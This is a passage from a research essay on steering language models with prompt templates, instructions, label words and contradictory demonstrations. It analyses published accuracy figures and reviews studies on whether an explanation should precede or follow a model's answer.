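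### Templates against settling examples

For text-davinci-002, settling examples were the weakest of the four methods for steering the model towards competing features, even though all eight examples directly contradict the unwanted rule. In the most extreme case, final punctuation, the model saw eight reviews whose labels matched their punctuation and not their sentiment, and it still went by sentiment in 98% of cases. Repeating a sentence about exclamation marks and full stops, with no contradictory examples, had far more effect.

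The researchers infer that in-context learning can fail to use information that the demonstrations contain. They think it may work partly by recognising a familiar task, which would explain why a few words sometimes have more effect than eight informative demonstrations. For Davinci, however, settling examples were the best method of steering towards competing features, with a gain of 18.6 points. On the sentiment pairs, they raised its score from 10.7% to 53.6%, compared with 37.4% for templates.

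Label words are the closest alternative to templates. They replace the digits with meaningful words and need no extra sentences. They can be almost completely effective when they suit the texts: "government" and "fiction" or "telephone" raised the score for genre to 96.6%, and "be" and "do" raised the score for the question word to 99.9%. They did much less for features that are hard to name in one word. For these features, the researchers put a question such as "Overlap?" before the labels "yes" and "no", and word overlap then scored lower than in the baseline on both tasks. Templates were less effective than the best label words but still had some effect where label words had none.

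### How strong a bias can a template overcome?

Si and colleagues conclude that all these methods work best when the model already favours the intended feature or has no strong bias, and that none consistently overrides a strong bias. This is true of the final scores. On the sentiment pairs, where text-davinci-002's bias was strongest, templates did better than any other method but still averaged only 48.3%.

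The researchers say they measure effectiveness by gains, and the largest gain was against the strongest bias. Templates added 45.6 points on the sentiment pairs, 32.4 on toxicity, 27.6 on entailment and 26.5 on question answering. This is partly because a score of 3% can rise much further than a score of 75%. Still, a template often has a large effect on a strong bias, though not as large as the user wants.

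They also say that features unrelated to meaning, such as length and word overlap, are hard to steer towards in all conditions. There is good evidence of this for word overlap. With text-davinci-002, no method took it above 52% in the entailment task or above 36% in question answering. How hard it is to steer towards length depends on the competing feature. Templates brought length to 96.4% when it competed with toxicity, 57.4% with sentiment, 53.8% with entailment and 50.1% with the answer to a question. A template that works for a feature in one task may therefore fail for the same feature in another.

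### Evidence from newer models

OpenAI has since retired both GPT-3 models, and nobody appears to have published a replication of the template experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. But later researchers have studied the other ways of specifying a feature, and their results are relevant to how far the comparison still holds.

Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification*, tested three open instruction-tuned models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 13B). One of their tasks took its sentence pairs from the same source as the GPT-3 experiment and again used entailment and genre as competing features. Each genre was associated with a label. Each prompt had four demonstrations, each with an instruction such as to base the judgement only on genre. The researchers compared this prompting with fine-tuning the models on many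 such instructions, so that the right answer for a given text depended on which feature the instruction specified.

Fine-tuning worked much better. To see whether a model obeyed an instruction to use genre, Lamb and colleagues varied how often the genre label matched the correct entailment label, from 90% down to 10%. A model that ignored the instruction and always judged entailment correctly would score 90% on genre at the first setting and 10% at the second. On genres absent from the training data, the scores of models without this fine-tuning fell in the same way, and the researchers conclude that these models didn't change their behaviour when the instruction changed.

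This makes the success of instructions with text-davinci-002 look less general, but the task was also harder. The instruction identified the feature but not which label went with each genre, and four random demonstrations might not include all three genres. Si and colleagues explained what 1 and 0 meant in both their instructions and their templates.

The GPT-3 experiment also never tested conflicting sources of information, since every instruction and template was meant to agree with the demonstrations. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) tests such conflicts in models that annotate texts according to a codebook, a list of labels with their definitions. One condition reassigns the definitions to different labels but keeps the demonstrations' original labels, and another changes the demonstrations' labels but keeps the original definitions. The example texts stay the same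 throughout, so any change in the answers must come from the definitions or the labels. A template that contradicted its demonstrations would be a natural addition to such a test.

The most recent comparison of words with examples used models that take images as well as text. For *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) built pictures in which two or three cues point to different objects, such as a photograph of one object with the name of another written across it. The model chose from 16 possible answers, and they counted how often its answer matched each cue. Their measure is close to h-accuracy, but leaves out answers that matched none of the cues.

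Wording the question to point to the intended cue was often enough to make a model use it. Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, used the written word in 6.6% of cases when the question was neutral and in 98.7% when the question pointed to the text. Wording had less effect on other cues. When the researchers asked about the object in the foreground or the one in the background, the four models they studied in most detail complied between 54% and 76% of the time. The researchers link such failures to cues that are hard to recover from the model's internal representation of the image.

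Five solved examples, all labelled by the intended cue, had almost no useful effect. Examples meant to steer a smaller Gemma model towards the object at the bottom of a picture raised its preference for the bottom to 95%, but examples meant to steer it towards the top had the same result. Gavrikov and colleagues then asked the models to explain the pattern in the examples. When the rule was to answer with the written word, the models identified it in 74% to 100% of their explanations but followed it in only 3% to 35% of their answers. The examples contained no explanations, so it remains unknown whether placing a fixed sentence about the written word before each answer would have closed that gap.

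## Why does a fixed sentence steer a model, and why does it sometimes fail?

A fixed sentence probably steers a model by splitting one decision into two. In the baseline prompt, the model goes straight from a review to a digit, with no clue to what the digit means. When the demonstrations contain template explanations, the model first writes a sentence about the new review and then picks a digit that matches it. Si and colleagues note in a caption that their prompts also induce such a sentence at test time. They didn't test why the method works, so this account is an inference from the prompt's layout and the scores.

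### Two choices instead of one

Suppose the intended feature is final punctuation. Before the test item, the prompt contains "The review ends with an exclamation mark ('!')" and "The review ends with a period ('.')" eight times each. These are the two obvious ways to continue, and only one is true of the new review. Written descriptions are more often right than wrong, so a model trained to predict text should favour the true one, and it can do so without working out what the labels stand for. Predicting the digit is even easier, because each sentence has appeared with the same digit all eight times and the model only has to repeat the pairing.

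Let a be the chance that the sentence is true of the test item, so that it matches h2, and let c be the chance that the label is the one that goes with the sentence. The answer matches h2 if the model writes the true sentence and follows it, or if it writes the false one and then fails to follow it. So

h2-accuracy = ac + (1 − a)(1 − c).

If the label always follows the sentence (c = 1), the score is simply a, the share of cases in which the model writes the true sentence. If the label follows nine times out of ten (c = 0.9), the score is 0.1 + 0.8a. A model that always wrote the true sentence would score 90%, one that did so three times in four would score 70%, and one that never did would score 10%. Occasional mistakes in choosing the label pull the score towards 50%. As long as c is above one half, only mistakes in choosing the sentence can take the score below 50%.

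Very high scores leave little room for error in either choice. The score is a weighted average of c and 1 − c, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. With a template, davinci's answers matched the question word 98.3% of the time, so c and, by the same reasoning, a must each be at least 98.3%, unless both were below 2%, which is hard to believe. All the templates end with "Therefore, the answer is" and a digit, so c was probably high for the others too. If so, most of the difference between features comes from how often the model wrote the true sentence.

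The formula assumes that the label depends on the review only through the sentence. But the review is still in the prompt when the model picks the digit, so a strong preference for sentiment could also affect that choice. Sentiment and punctuation disagree on every test item, so a false sentence about punctuation always leads to the same digit as sentiment. The model might therefore follow false sentences more reliably than true ones. If it wrote the true sentence 90% of the time, but followed only 80% of the true sentences and all of the false ones, it would score 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%.

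### Three ways to miss

The first choice can go wrong in at least three ways. The model may not recognise the feature, and so guess between the sentences. It may write the same sentence every time. Or it may choose the sentence by the default feature, h1, even though the words describe h2. The table shows how often a model with each of these failures would write the sentence that goes with label 1, and the score that would result.

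| How the model chooses its sentence | When h1 = 1, h2 = 0 | When h1 = 0, h2 = 1 | a | Score if c = 1 | Score if c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By h2, as intended | 0% | 100% | 1 | 100% | 90% |
| By guessing | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Always the sentence for 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| By h1 | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0% | 10% |

Word overlap is the best candidate for a feature that a model can't recognise, as Si and colleagues suspect. To judge it, the model has to check every word of one sentence against all the words of another. The strongest evidence comes from the prompts with settling examples, where overlap fitted all sixteen demonstrations and the entailment label fitted only eight, no better than chance. Text-davinci-002's answers still matched overlap only 51.9% of the time. The model had stopped following entailment without starting to follow overlap, as one would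 expect if it couldn't detect overlap.

The same explanation doesn't work for davinci. Its answers matched overlap 69.5% of the time with no template, so it must have been sensitive to overlap or something closely related. It lost that advantage when it had to write a sentence first. Perhaps it could use the cue to pick a digit but couldn't connect it to the words "All words from the second sentence also appear in the first sentence."

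An inability to judge length doesn't explain the length results well either. The same template worked far better on online comments than on reviews, so text-davinci-002 could evidently tell short comments from long ones. Reviews may have been harder to judge, for example if their lengths were closer to 40 words, but a simpler explanation is that sentiment competed with length as the feature the model used.

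A model that always wrote the same sentence and followed it would score exactly 50%, because the test set is balanced. A model that guessed would usually score only close to 50%. Each score rests on 3,600 answers, from 1,200 test items for each of three sets of demonstrations, and random guesses would round to 50.0% about one time in 25. With the overlap templates, davinci scored 50.0% in the entailment task and 50.1% in question answering. When the researchers replaced the digits with "yes" and "no" after the question "Overlap?", it again scored 50.0% in question answering. A repeated answer fits these figures better than guessing does, although the appendix contains dozens of scores and a few would be this close to 50% by chance. Calibration might not have prevented the repetition, because the sentence the model wrote would already have determined the digit.

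A subtler failure occurs when the model chooses the sentence by h1, sentiment. In the demonstrations for punctuation, the sentence about exclamation marks appears with eight favourable reviews, and the one about periods with eight unfavourable ones. These pairings fit sentiment as well as they fit punctuation, so a model could write that a review ends with an exclamation mark whenever the reviewer is pleased. Only the meaning of the words favours punctuation, so a template removes the ambiguity only if the model uses that meaning.

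Scores well below 50% suggest this kind of failure, since neither guessing nor repetition produces them. When the templates stated whether a review contained "food" or "nice", davinci's answers matched that feature 28.0% of the time and text-davinci-002's 32.6%. If davinci always followed its own sentence, it wrote a false statement about the word in 72% of cases, and about capitals in reviews in 75%. It may instead have written true sentences and then given the digit that fitted the sentiment, which would be a failure of the second choice.

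Either way, such a low score shows that the model was still doing the old task fairly well. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) uses similar logic to test small language models. The researchers give a model a familiar task with an unusual instruction and score the answer against the usual solution. If the model produces the usual solution, it knows the task and has failed to follow the instruction.

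Si and colleagues don't report the sentences that the models wrote, and the published scores aren't enough to tell these failures apart. A model could also mix them, for example by using sentiment half the time and punctuation the other half. Saving the generated text would solve most of the problem. The share of outputs containing each sentence, calculated separately for the two halves of the test set, would give the middle columns of the table, and comparing each sentence with its digit would give c.

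Gavrikov and colleagues did look at what their models wrote, and distinguish three ways that solved examples with pictures fail. For one pair of cues, the models described only one of the two objects in the picture. For other pairs, such as foreground and background, they mostly described both objects but almost never identified the difference between them as the rule. In the third kind of failure, which affected both position and written words, they stated a rule but did not apply it. The models wrote these explanations in response to a separate request rather than immediately before an answer, so the explanations don't measure a and c directly.

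The same researchers also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal signals. At the best layer of each model, the probes identified the objects at the left and right, or the top and bottom, with 96% to 99% accuracy, but reached at most 86% for foreground and background. A similar probe for word overlap in an open language model would test the inability explanation without relying on the model's answers.

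### Two oddities in the printed templates

Two of the less successful templates may have failed because of mistakes in the prompts. One is the template for capitals in online comments, which has the same wording for both labels in the appendix. If the experiments used that wording, the model would write the same words for every comment and then pick a digit much as it did in the baseline. This is consistent with text-davinci-002's score, which barely changed. It is less consistent with davinci's score, which fell from 67.6% to 57.0%, though the eight false statements in the prompt could have contributed to that drop.

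If the mistake is only in the appendix, text-davinci-002's result is a real failure, which is rather surprising given how well templates worked on the other toxicity pairs. The matching template for reviews includes "does not contain", so someone may have left those words out when copying it. Leaving the pair out would make little difference to the overall comparison, raising text-davinci-002's average gain from templates towards competing features from 33.8 points to about 35.4.

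For negation, the template and the instruction attach the label 1 to opposite values. The label words agree with the template, since "yes" in answer to "Negation?" stands for 1. Only the instruction steered text-davinci-002 strongly, even though it conflicts with the other two. With label words, the score was 33.8%, slightly below the baseline.

Suppose first that 1 meant "contains negation" in the demonstrations. Then the instruction contradicted all sixteen of them and still worked best. The model would have had to take the feature from the instruction and work out from the examples which digit went with which value. That is possible, but one result is weak evidence for it.

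If 1 meant "no negation", the template was false in every demonstration. A model that wrote a true sentence about the test item would get the digit wrong, while one that copied the false pairings would get it right. The template's score of 43.8% would reflect this conflict and not be evidence that templates are weak. This reading explains the scores more easily, but it requires two faulty prompts (the template and the label words) instead of one. The third possibility is that only the printed instruction is wrong, in which case the results mean what they appear to mean. Davinci's scores don't help decide between these possibilities, because all four methods scored between 48.0% and 54.6% on it. Si and colleagues released their code, which should show what the models received.

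### A rule in words and a named value

Even a faultless template does two things that could each steer a model. It states the rule in words, and it has the model name the feature's value for the new text before giving the label. If the template succeeds, that alone doesn't show which of the two steered the model.

The other methods in the experiment partly separate stating the rule from naming the value. An instruction states the rule, but the model still answers with a bare digit. With label words, the model answers with the value itself ("short" or "long"), and the prompt includes at most a brief question about the feature. Davinci improves with label words but not with instructions, which suggests that naming the value matters more than stating the rule for a base model, although repetition could be the reason instead.

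Several additional prompts would help:

- Every demonstration could include the same reminder, such as "The answer depends on the final punctuation mark", whatever its label. The model would then read about the feature sixteen times without ever naming its value.
- A bare "!" or "." could replace the full sentence before the digit. The model would name the value, but no sentence would state the rule.
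- Two invented words could replace the values, as in "The review is dax. Therefore, the answer is 1." This would keep the extra step and remove its meaning, so any gain would have to come from the format.
- The demonstrations could contain the usual templates, while the researchers make the model give its digit for the test item immediately. If the gain survived, the model wouldn't need to write a sentence of its own.
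- The researchers could write the sentence for the test item themselves. A true sentence sets a to 1, so the score would show how often the model follows true sentences. A false one would show how often it follows those.

The invented words would make the most useful comparison with ordinary templates, because the two prompts would have the same layout and pairings and almost the same length. If the two-choice account is right, the model should largely keep its original preference and only learn to write "dax" for favourable reviews.

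*Watch and Learn* (2026) has already used similar controls in a study of training. It fine-tuned a model on pictures with solved examples from which the model had to infer an unstated rule, then repeated the training with the rule written into the prompt and everything else the same. In the two reported comparisons, the model gained 17.0 and 22.0 points over the untrained version when the rule was hidden, but only 12.1 and 12.3 when it was stated. Shuffling the answers in the examples also had less effect on the model trained with the stated rule. The researchers conclude that this model had learned to read the rule and relied less on the examples.

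When they also removed the examples and kept the stated rule, the average score over five tasks was 61.5, compared with 59.0 for the untrained model and 76.2 for the one trained on examples with a hidden rule. These results come from changes to the model's weights, so they don't carry over directly to GPT-3 prompts, but they raise the possibility that a template makes a model rely less on the pairs of reviews and digits. This does no harm when the pairs are ambiguous, but it could if the template were wrong.

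### How a model settles a conflict between rules

*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) examines what happens inside a network when two rules compete. The researchers used four open models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In one task, the models had to infer an arithmetic operation from solved examples. In another, they had to learn the meanings of invented words. The researchers then changed a single example so that it followed a different rule.

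One bad example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. Accuracy still fell when the prompt also included seven correct examples. Among the arithmetic answers that changed from right to wrong, 81% for one Qwen3 model and 71% for one Llama model followed the operation in the bad example.

This is almost the reverse of what happened with text-davinci-002, which went by sentiment in 98% of cases despite eight reviews that contradicted it. The difference probably comes from what the models already tended to do. Jiao and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which their models did no better than chance without examples, so the examples didn't have to override an existing tendency. Sentiment is a familiar task, and models already tend strongly towards it. In such cases, a template may work better than contradictory examples because it changes the model's first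 step from picking a digit to describing the text.

Using linear probes, the researchers found signs of both the correct and the wrong operation in the early and middle layers. They also changed the prompt so that the model had to name the operation, then translated the internal signals at each layer into predicted words. Confident predictions appeared only in the late layers. In the last layer they report, the correct operation had a probability of 0.53 and the wrong one 0.00 when all the examples agreed. With one bad example, the probabilities were 0.39 and 0.22. The researchers infer that a model first represents both operations and resolves the conflict only in the late layers, sometimes wrongly.

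Some attention heads in the early and middle layers gave certain positions in the prompt extra attention and reacted strongly to a bad example there. Some late heads supported the correct rule much less when a bad example appeared. Switching off eight of the early ones improved one Llama model's performance on corrupted prompts by about 11% in relative terms, and switching off five of the late ones improved the smallest Qwen3 model's by about 10%. Switching off random heads made performance worse. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, however, the gains never reached 2%, so these heads explain only part of the problem.

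*When Context Misleads* (2026) also points to the late layers. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, the researchers looked for neurons that became more active after misleading demonstrations and directly favoured the answer those demonstrations suggested. The strongest candidates were mostly in layers 33 to 35. The researchers don't claim that these neurons do nothing else or that earlier layers don't contribute. They also found that larger Qwen3 models were better at ordinary in-context learning but more likely to give the misleading answer.

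Both studies used demonstrations that were wrong or misleading, whereas the demonstrations in a template prompt fit both rules. If a model still represents both rules and chooses between them late, a template could influence the choice by adding text about one of them before the label. Researchers could check this in an open model by training probes for sentiment and punctuation and reading them just before and just after the model writes its sentence. If the sentence determines the choice, the punctuation signal should grow relative to the sentiment signal between the two readings. If the model chose its sentence by sentiment, the sentiment signal would already be stronger before the first word about punctuation appeared.

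## Does the explanation have to come before the answer?

Si and colleagues always put the template sentence before the label, and the idea that a template splits one decision into two depends on this order. They didn't test the reverse order, but other researchers have compared the two for free-form explanations, first by training networks and later by prompting.

### The first comparison

The comparison began with *e-SNLI*, in which Camburu and colleagues collected written explanations for a dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs, each labeled entailment, contradiction or neutral. Their predict-then-explain network started each explanation from the word for the label it had predicted. It predicted 83.96% of the test labels correctly, practically the same as the 84.01% for a network trained without explanations.

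Accuracy fell to 81.71% with explain-then-predict, where the network that chose the label received only the explanation, not the sentence pair. A few-shot prompt is less strict, because the model can still use the input when it picks a label.

The explanations were better when the label came last, though. The researchers judged 64.27% of the explanations for the first 100 test pairs correct with the label last, and 34.68% with the label first. The 34.68% covers only the 80 pairs that the network labelled correctly. Order can explain only part of this difference. The network with the higher score also had attention, which let it look back at individual words, and a version without attention scored 49.8%. The researchers had also tuned the label-first network for accurate labels and the other for good explanations.

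### Wording that gives the label away

The network that read explanations recovered the label 96.83% of the time when people had written the explanations. If it read machine-written explanations equally well, about 84% of them must have pointed to the right label, which is also the accuracy of the network that predicted labels directly. The graders accepted far fewer than 84% as correct, so many explanations must have pointed to the right label without giving a sound reason for it.

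The explanations could reveal the label through their wording. The annotators knew the label before they wrote, and they tended to use different phrases for different labels. "Just because … doesn't mean …" signals a neutral pair, and "implies" signals entailment. Most of the explanations did reveal the label, though Camburu and colleagues point out that an explanation needn't. For example, "A woman is a person" explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park."

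The researchers removed the most blatant cases by having people rewrite any explanation fewer than ten edits away from one of their stock formulas. These explanations made up 11% of the dataset. But the formulas contained the whole premise or hypothesis, so an explanation could use the same phrases around other words and not be caught. One of the trained networks, for example, wrote that just because some men are in the middle of a street doesn't mean they are posing for a picture.

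In another experiment, a network given only the hypothesis got 66 of 100 labels right, because words such as "nobody" or "sleeping" often appear in contradictions. A similar network that wrote explanations from the hypothesis alone got only about 7 of 100 right. The researchers conclude that shortcuts are roughly ten times less useful for explanations than for labels. That is true of correct explanations, but a network that predicts the label from an explanation only needs a phrase typical of that label, even if the explanation is wrong. A network that can predict two labels in three from the hypothesis could probably produce the matching phrase about as often. Passing the explanations written from the hypothesis alone to the label-predicting network would have tested this.

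Template explanations are an extreme case because they use a single sentence for each label. This helps with steering, but it also means the sentence can come before the answer without contributing any reasoning.

### What the order changes

A model's own explanation can influence its label only if the explanation comes first. Ye and Durrett make this argument for greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next piece of text. The argument would also hold for ordinary sampling. It would not hold for a search that compares complete responses, because the search could choose a label on the strength of a more likely explanation after it.

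*Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models* suggests that models give more weight to whatever comes last in each demonstration, so an explanation may count for more after the label than before it. A difference in accuracy between the two orders could therefore come from the demonstrations rather than from the model's own explanation.

There is direct evidence that labels depend on explanations that precede them. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* tested 75 models with ten demonstrations in each order, explanation first and label first. Models tended to give labels probabilities closer to 0 or 1 after writing an explanation. The paper also notes that only reasoning written before an answer can have caused it, which matters for judging whether a stated reason is honest.

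### Both orders on four older models

Ye and Durrett compared label-only prompts with both orders on four models: OPT, an open model from Meta with 175 billion parameters, and three from OpenAI. Two of these, davinci and text-davinci-002, are the ones that Si and colleagues later steered with templates. The other, text-davinci-001, is an earlier instruction-tuned model that Ye and Durrett call InstructGPT. They used 250 test items from each of three datasets:

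- **Synth** has eight short sentences about invented people, followed by a question such as "Who hangs out with a student?" The explanation combines two of the sentences: Danielle is a student, and Mary hangs out with Danielle.
- **AdvHotpot** has questions that require facts from two paragraphs, with two misleading paragraphs added. The researchers balanced the test set between questions that the model had answered correctly and incorrectly in an earlier run.
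- **e-SNLI** has the sentence pairs and human explanations described above.

The prompts had 16, 6 and 32 demonstrations respectively. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five sets of demonstrations for InstructGPT and three for the other models.

| Dataset | Model | Labels only | Explanation first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synth | OPT | 40.5 | 29.6 | 40.2 |
| | davinci | 49.5 | 47.1 | 51.3 |
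| | InstructGPT | 54.8 | 58.5 | 53.6 |
| | text-davinci-002 | 72.0 | 86.9 | 81.1 |
| AdvHotpot | OPT | 49.7 | 52.6 | 43.3 |
| | davinci | 49.1 | 54.1 | 48.7 |
| | InstructGPT | 53.2 | 58.2 | 51.5 |
| | text-davinci-002 | 77.7 | 82.4 | 77.2 |
| e-SNLI | OPT | 44.0 | 39.3 | 43.4 |
| | davinci | 43.3 | 40.4 | 48.7 |
| | InstructGPT | 56.8 | 41.8 | 59.4 |
| | text-davinci-002 | 69.1 | 75.6 | 69.4 |

(The paper's prose gives InstructGPT's improvement on AdvHotpot as 56.8 to 59.4, but the table shows that these are its e-SNLI scores without explanations and with the answer first.)

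Putting the explanation first gave the higher score in seven of the twelve rows. On AdvHotpot, it raised every model's score by three to five points, while putting the answer first lowered every score, some slightly and others substantially. But on e-SNLI, three of the four models did worse with the explanation first than with no explanation, and InstructGPT's scores with the two orders differed by 17.6 points. Ye and Durrett conclude that the better order depends on the task.

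Only text-davinci-002 did better with the explanation first on all three datasets. The researchers don't know why, since OpenAI had published little about how the model differed from its predecessors. Instruction training alone doesn't explain it, because InstructGPT had that too. Differences in ability may be part of the reason. In Synth, two of the people always fit the verb in the question, so a model that matched the verb and then guessed between them would score 50%. The three weaker models scored only slightly above 50%, or below it. They may not have been able to combine two facts, whether the explanation came before or after the answer.

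Adding explanations after the answers in the prompt raised text-davinci-002's score on Synth from 72.0% to 81.1%, which is the best evidence that demonstrated explanations help by themselves. The model also wrote its own explanation after its answer, too late to affect it, so the gain must have come from the explanations in the prompt. Putting the explanation before the answer added about six more points. Scores varied by about three points between sets of demonstrations, so the sizes of these two gains are only rough.

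Ye and Durrett contrast these modest gains with the large ones that others had found on tasks like arithmetic, where, according to Wei and colleagues, reasoning placed after the answer brought no real benefit. On e-SNLI, Davinci scored 8.3 points higher with the answer first. In the template experiment, templates placed before the label had raised its entailment score by only about five points. That order may partly explain the small gain, although the experiments used different explanations and test items.

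### True explanations and explanations that fit

Ye and Durrett also judged the explanations that the models wrote. They called an explanation factual if it agrees with the input, and consistent if the model's answer follows from it. A program could check both on Synth, and the researchers read the explanations for the other two datasets themselves. They used one set of demonstrations for each row, so the accuracy figures differ slightly from those above.

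| Dataset and model | Order | Accuracy | Factual | Consistent | Factuality matches correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synth, OPT | Explanation first | 30.0 | 77.2 | 47.2 | 45.6 |
| | Answer first | 39.6 | 64.0 | 81.2 | 69.2 |
| Synth, davinci | Explanation first | 46.8 | 59.2 | 64.8 | 66.8 |
| | Answer first | 52.4 | 52.4 | 83.2 | 78.4 |
| Synth, InstructGPT | Explanation first | 58.4 | 72.8 | 64.8 | 66.5 |
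| | Answer first | 54.8 | 51.6 | 95.2 | 89.6 |
| Synth, text-davinci-002 | Explanation first | 86.0 | 91.6 | 85.2 | 91.2 |
| | Answer first | 81.6 | 83.2 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| AdvHotpot, InstructGPT | Explanation first | 62.0 | 79.6 | 91.2 | 80.0 |
| | Answer first | 54.0 | 69.2 | 82.0 | 77.6 |

The last column is the percentage of items with either a factual explanation and a right answer or a nonfactual explanation and a wrong answer.

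On Synth, all four models wrote more factual explanations when the explanation came first and more consistent ones when the answer came first. In one answer-first example, a model was asked who calls a governor and answered Tiffany, because Nicholas is a governor and Tiffany calls Nicholas. Tiffany does call Nicholas, but the text describes him as a musician, so the explanation is false even though it fully supports the answer. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) found something similar when it supplied the label. A correct label improved the explanation, while a wrong one led the model to write a rambling, confused justification for it.

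A model that explains before it answers can copy two true sentences that don't answer the question. Its explanation would then be factual but inconsistent, which could account for OPT's unusual combination of 77.2% factual and 47.2% consistent explanations. Consistency is therefore an imperfect measure of how often a model follows its own explanation. This failure is less likely with templates, because each template sentence always comes with the same digit.

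The pattern was different on AdvHotpot, where putting the explanation first improved both measures. For e-SNLI, the researchers graded only consistency, and only when the answer came first. They found that 98.8% of InstructGPT's explanations were consistent with its answers, although only 62.0% of the answers were right, so an explanation can be consistent with an answer without being evidence that the answer is correct.

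### Using the explanation to check the answer

A nonfactual explanation can warn that the answer may be wrong. When InstructGPT answered before explaining on Synth, the factuality of its explanation matched the correctness of its answer in 89.6% of cases. Ye and Durrett used this to correct its answers. They took the model's five most likely answers in order, had a program check each explanation against the text, and kept the first answer whose explanation was factual. Accuracy rose to 74.8%, from 54.8% in the table. The explanations came after the answers but still changed the final result, because a program outside the model used them to reject answers.

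For e-SNLI, where facts are harder to check, they adjusted the model's label probabilities with a small trained formula:

p̂ = softmax( W[p; v] + b )

Here p contains the model's probabilities for the three labels, and v is the share of the explanation's words that also appear in the premise. The researchers learned W and b from labelled examples, and softmax turns the results back into probabilities. With 128 labelled examples, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 68.5%. The same adjustment without v reached 65.4%, so about two thirds of the gain came from correcting the probabilities and one third from the explanation. With only 32 examples, v made no difference.

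On AdvHotpot, the researchers tried to predict which answers to trust. They plotted accuracy against the share of questions answered and measured the area under the curve, which is larger when a model's most confident answers are its most accurate. Label-only prompts scored 59.6 and explanation-first prompts 64.4. A similar word-overlap adjustment raised the explanation-first score to 68.8, which is 9.2 points above label-only prompts, although the paper's text gives the gain as 7. The adjustment raised the answer-first score from 58.4 to 62.6.

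Many template sentences would be even easier to check. A line of code can check whether a review ends with an exclamation mark, so a researcher could reject any false sentence and make the model try again. This would be another way to test how often a model follows true sentences, though it would be pointless for sorting reviews by punctuation, which the code could do alone.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

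Recent comparisons still don't agree on whether the explanation or the answer should come first. The clearest results are for calculation. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, tested Qwen2.5 7B, an open model, on school arithmetic and competition mathematics. It solved only about 23% of the arithmetic problems when it had to state the answer first, and the researchers put its largest relative loss of accuracy at 67%. A model that must answer first has no written intermediate results to use.

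Classification gives a more mixed picture:

- *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) found significant differences between the orders for GPT-4 on three datasets, mostly in favour of predicting first. Gemini 1.5 showed no significant difference.
- *FEANEL* (2025) had GPT-4o classify errors in schoolchildren's English essays. Without a demonstration, explaining first improved the labels but made the explanations worse. With one detailed demonstration, it was better on nearly every measure.
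- *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) used a model to score texts. Its scores agreed better with human ratings when it gave the score before the explanation.
- *CausalSpatial* (2026) found no consistent benefit from answering first in questions about objects in space.

*Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* comes closest to repeating the e-SNLI comparison, with a picture in place of the premise. For contradictions, Qwen2.5-VL 7B had an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 79.2 with the explanation first and 52.1 with the answer first. LLaVA 1.5 did better with the answer first, scoring 75.6 compared with 62.4. After fine-tuning on explanations, both models did better with the answer first for every label, by one to five points. The 2018 networks had shown a difference of about the same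 size.

The study's results on matching captions to pictures show that a large difference can be misleading. Qwen had to choose between two images. When the first image was correct, it scored 71.5% with the explanation first and 42.5% with the answer first. When the second was correct, it scored 55.5% with the explanation first and 82.5% with the answer first. The order mainly affected how often Qwen chose the second image. It hardly affected overall accuracy, which averaged 63.5% with the explanation first and 62.5% with the answer first. The same could happen with templates, which is another reason to report the two halves of a test set separately.

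### When the answer only looks as if it came first

An answer's position on the page doesn't always show when the model worked it out. Yu and colleagues also tested LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which drafts all parts of its response together and settles the ones it is most confident about first. On the arithmetic problems, it scored about 55% whether the explanation came before or after the answer. On artificial problems, it settled the answer to a simple addition after about 10 of 256 steps but took about 203 for a nested formula, even though the answer came first in the text. When they forced it to work from left to right, it settled both answers within about 13 steps.

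*Exploring MLLMs Perception of Network Visualization Principles* (2025) found that Qwen2.5 was slightly more accurate when it answered first, and suggests that the models it used had already reasoned implicitly. Even if this is wrong for Qwen2.5, a prompt that puts the label first in the visible reply doesn't stop a current reasoning model from reasoning about the label beforehand. The conditioning argument applies to the order in which a model generates text, including text the user doesn't see.

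### When a later explanation still helps

Asking a model to explain its answer afterwards can improve the answer. In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) told models to state the answer immediately and then justify it. This improved accuracy over asking for the answer alone in 99 of 117 combinations of model and benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 19.8% to 28.7% on one mathematics contest. Since the justification came after the answer, the benefit must have come from the instruction to give one. Many of the gains were small in absolute terms, and the researchers didn't compare this method with having the model reason before answering.

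A similar effect occurs in training. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 400-million-parameter model to label prompts as safe or unsafe. When they used LoRA, a method that adjusts a small set of added weights, training the model to write a one-sentence reason after its label improved accuracy by 4.0 points. A content-free sentence of the same length did not improve accuracy. Because the reason came after the label, it could affect the label only through training, much as explanations after the labels in a prompt can affect a new answer only as examples.

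These results make it plausible that a template could steer a model even if it comes after the label. Each demonstration would read "1. The review ends with an exclamation mark ('!')", and the model would give its digit before writing a sentence. This would test whether the model needs to write the sentence first. Making the model skip its sentence also tests this, but here the response would follow the format of the demonstrations.

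The sentence after the digit would also be informative. A model that had chosen the digit by sentiment might then describe the punctuation correctly, which would contradict its answer. Or it might write that a favourable review ends with an exclamation mark when it ends with a full stop, much as InstructGPT wrongly called Nicholas a governor.

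## What do models take from demonstrated reasoning, its content or its form?

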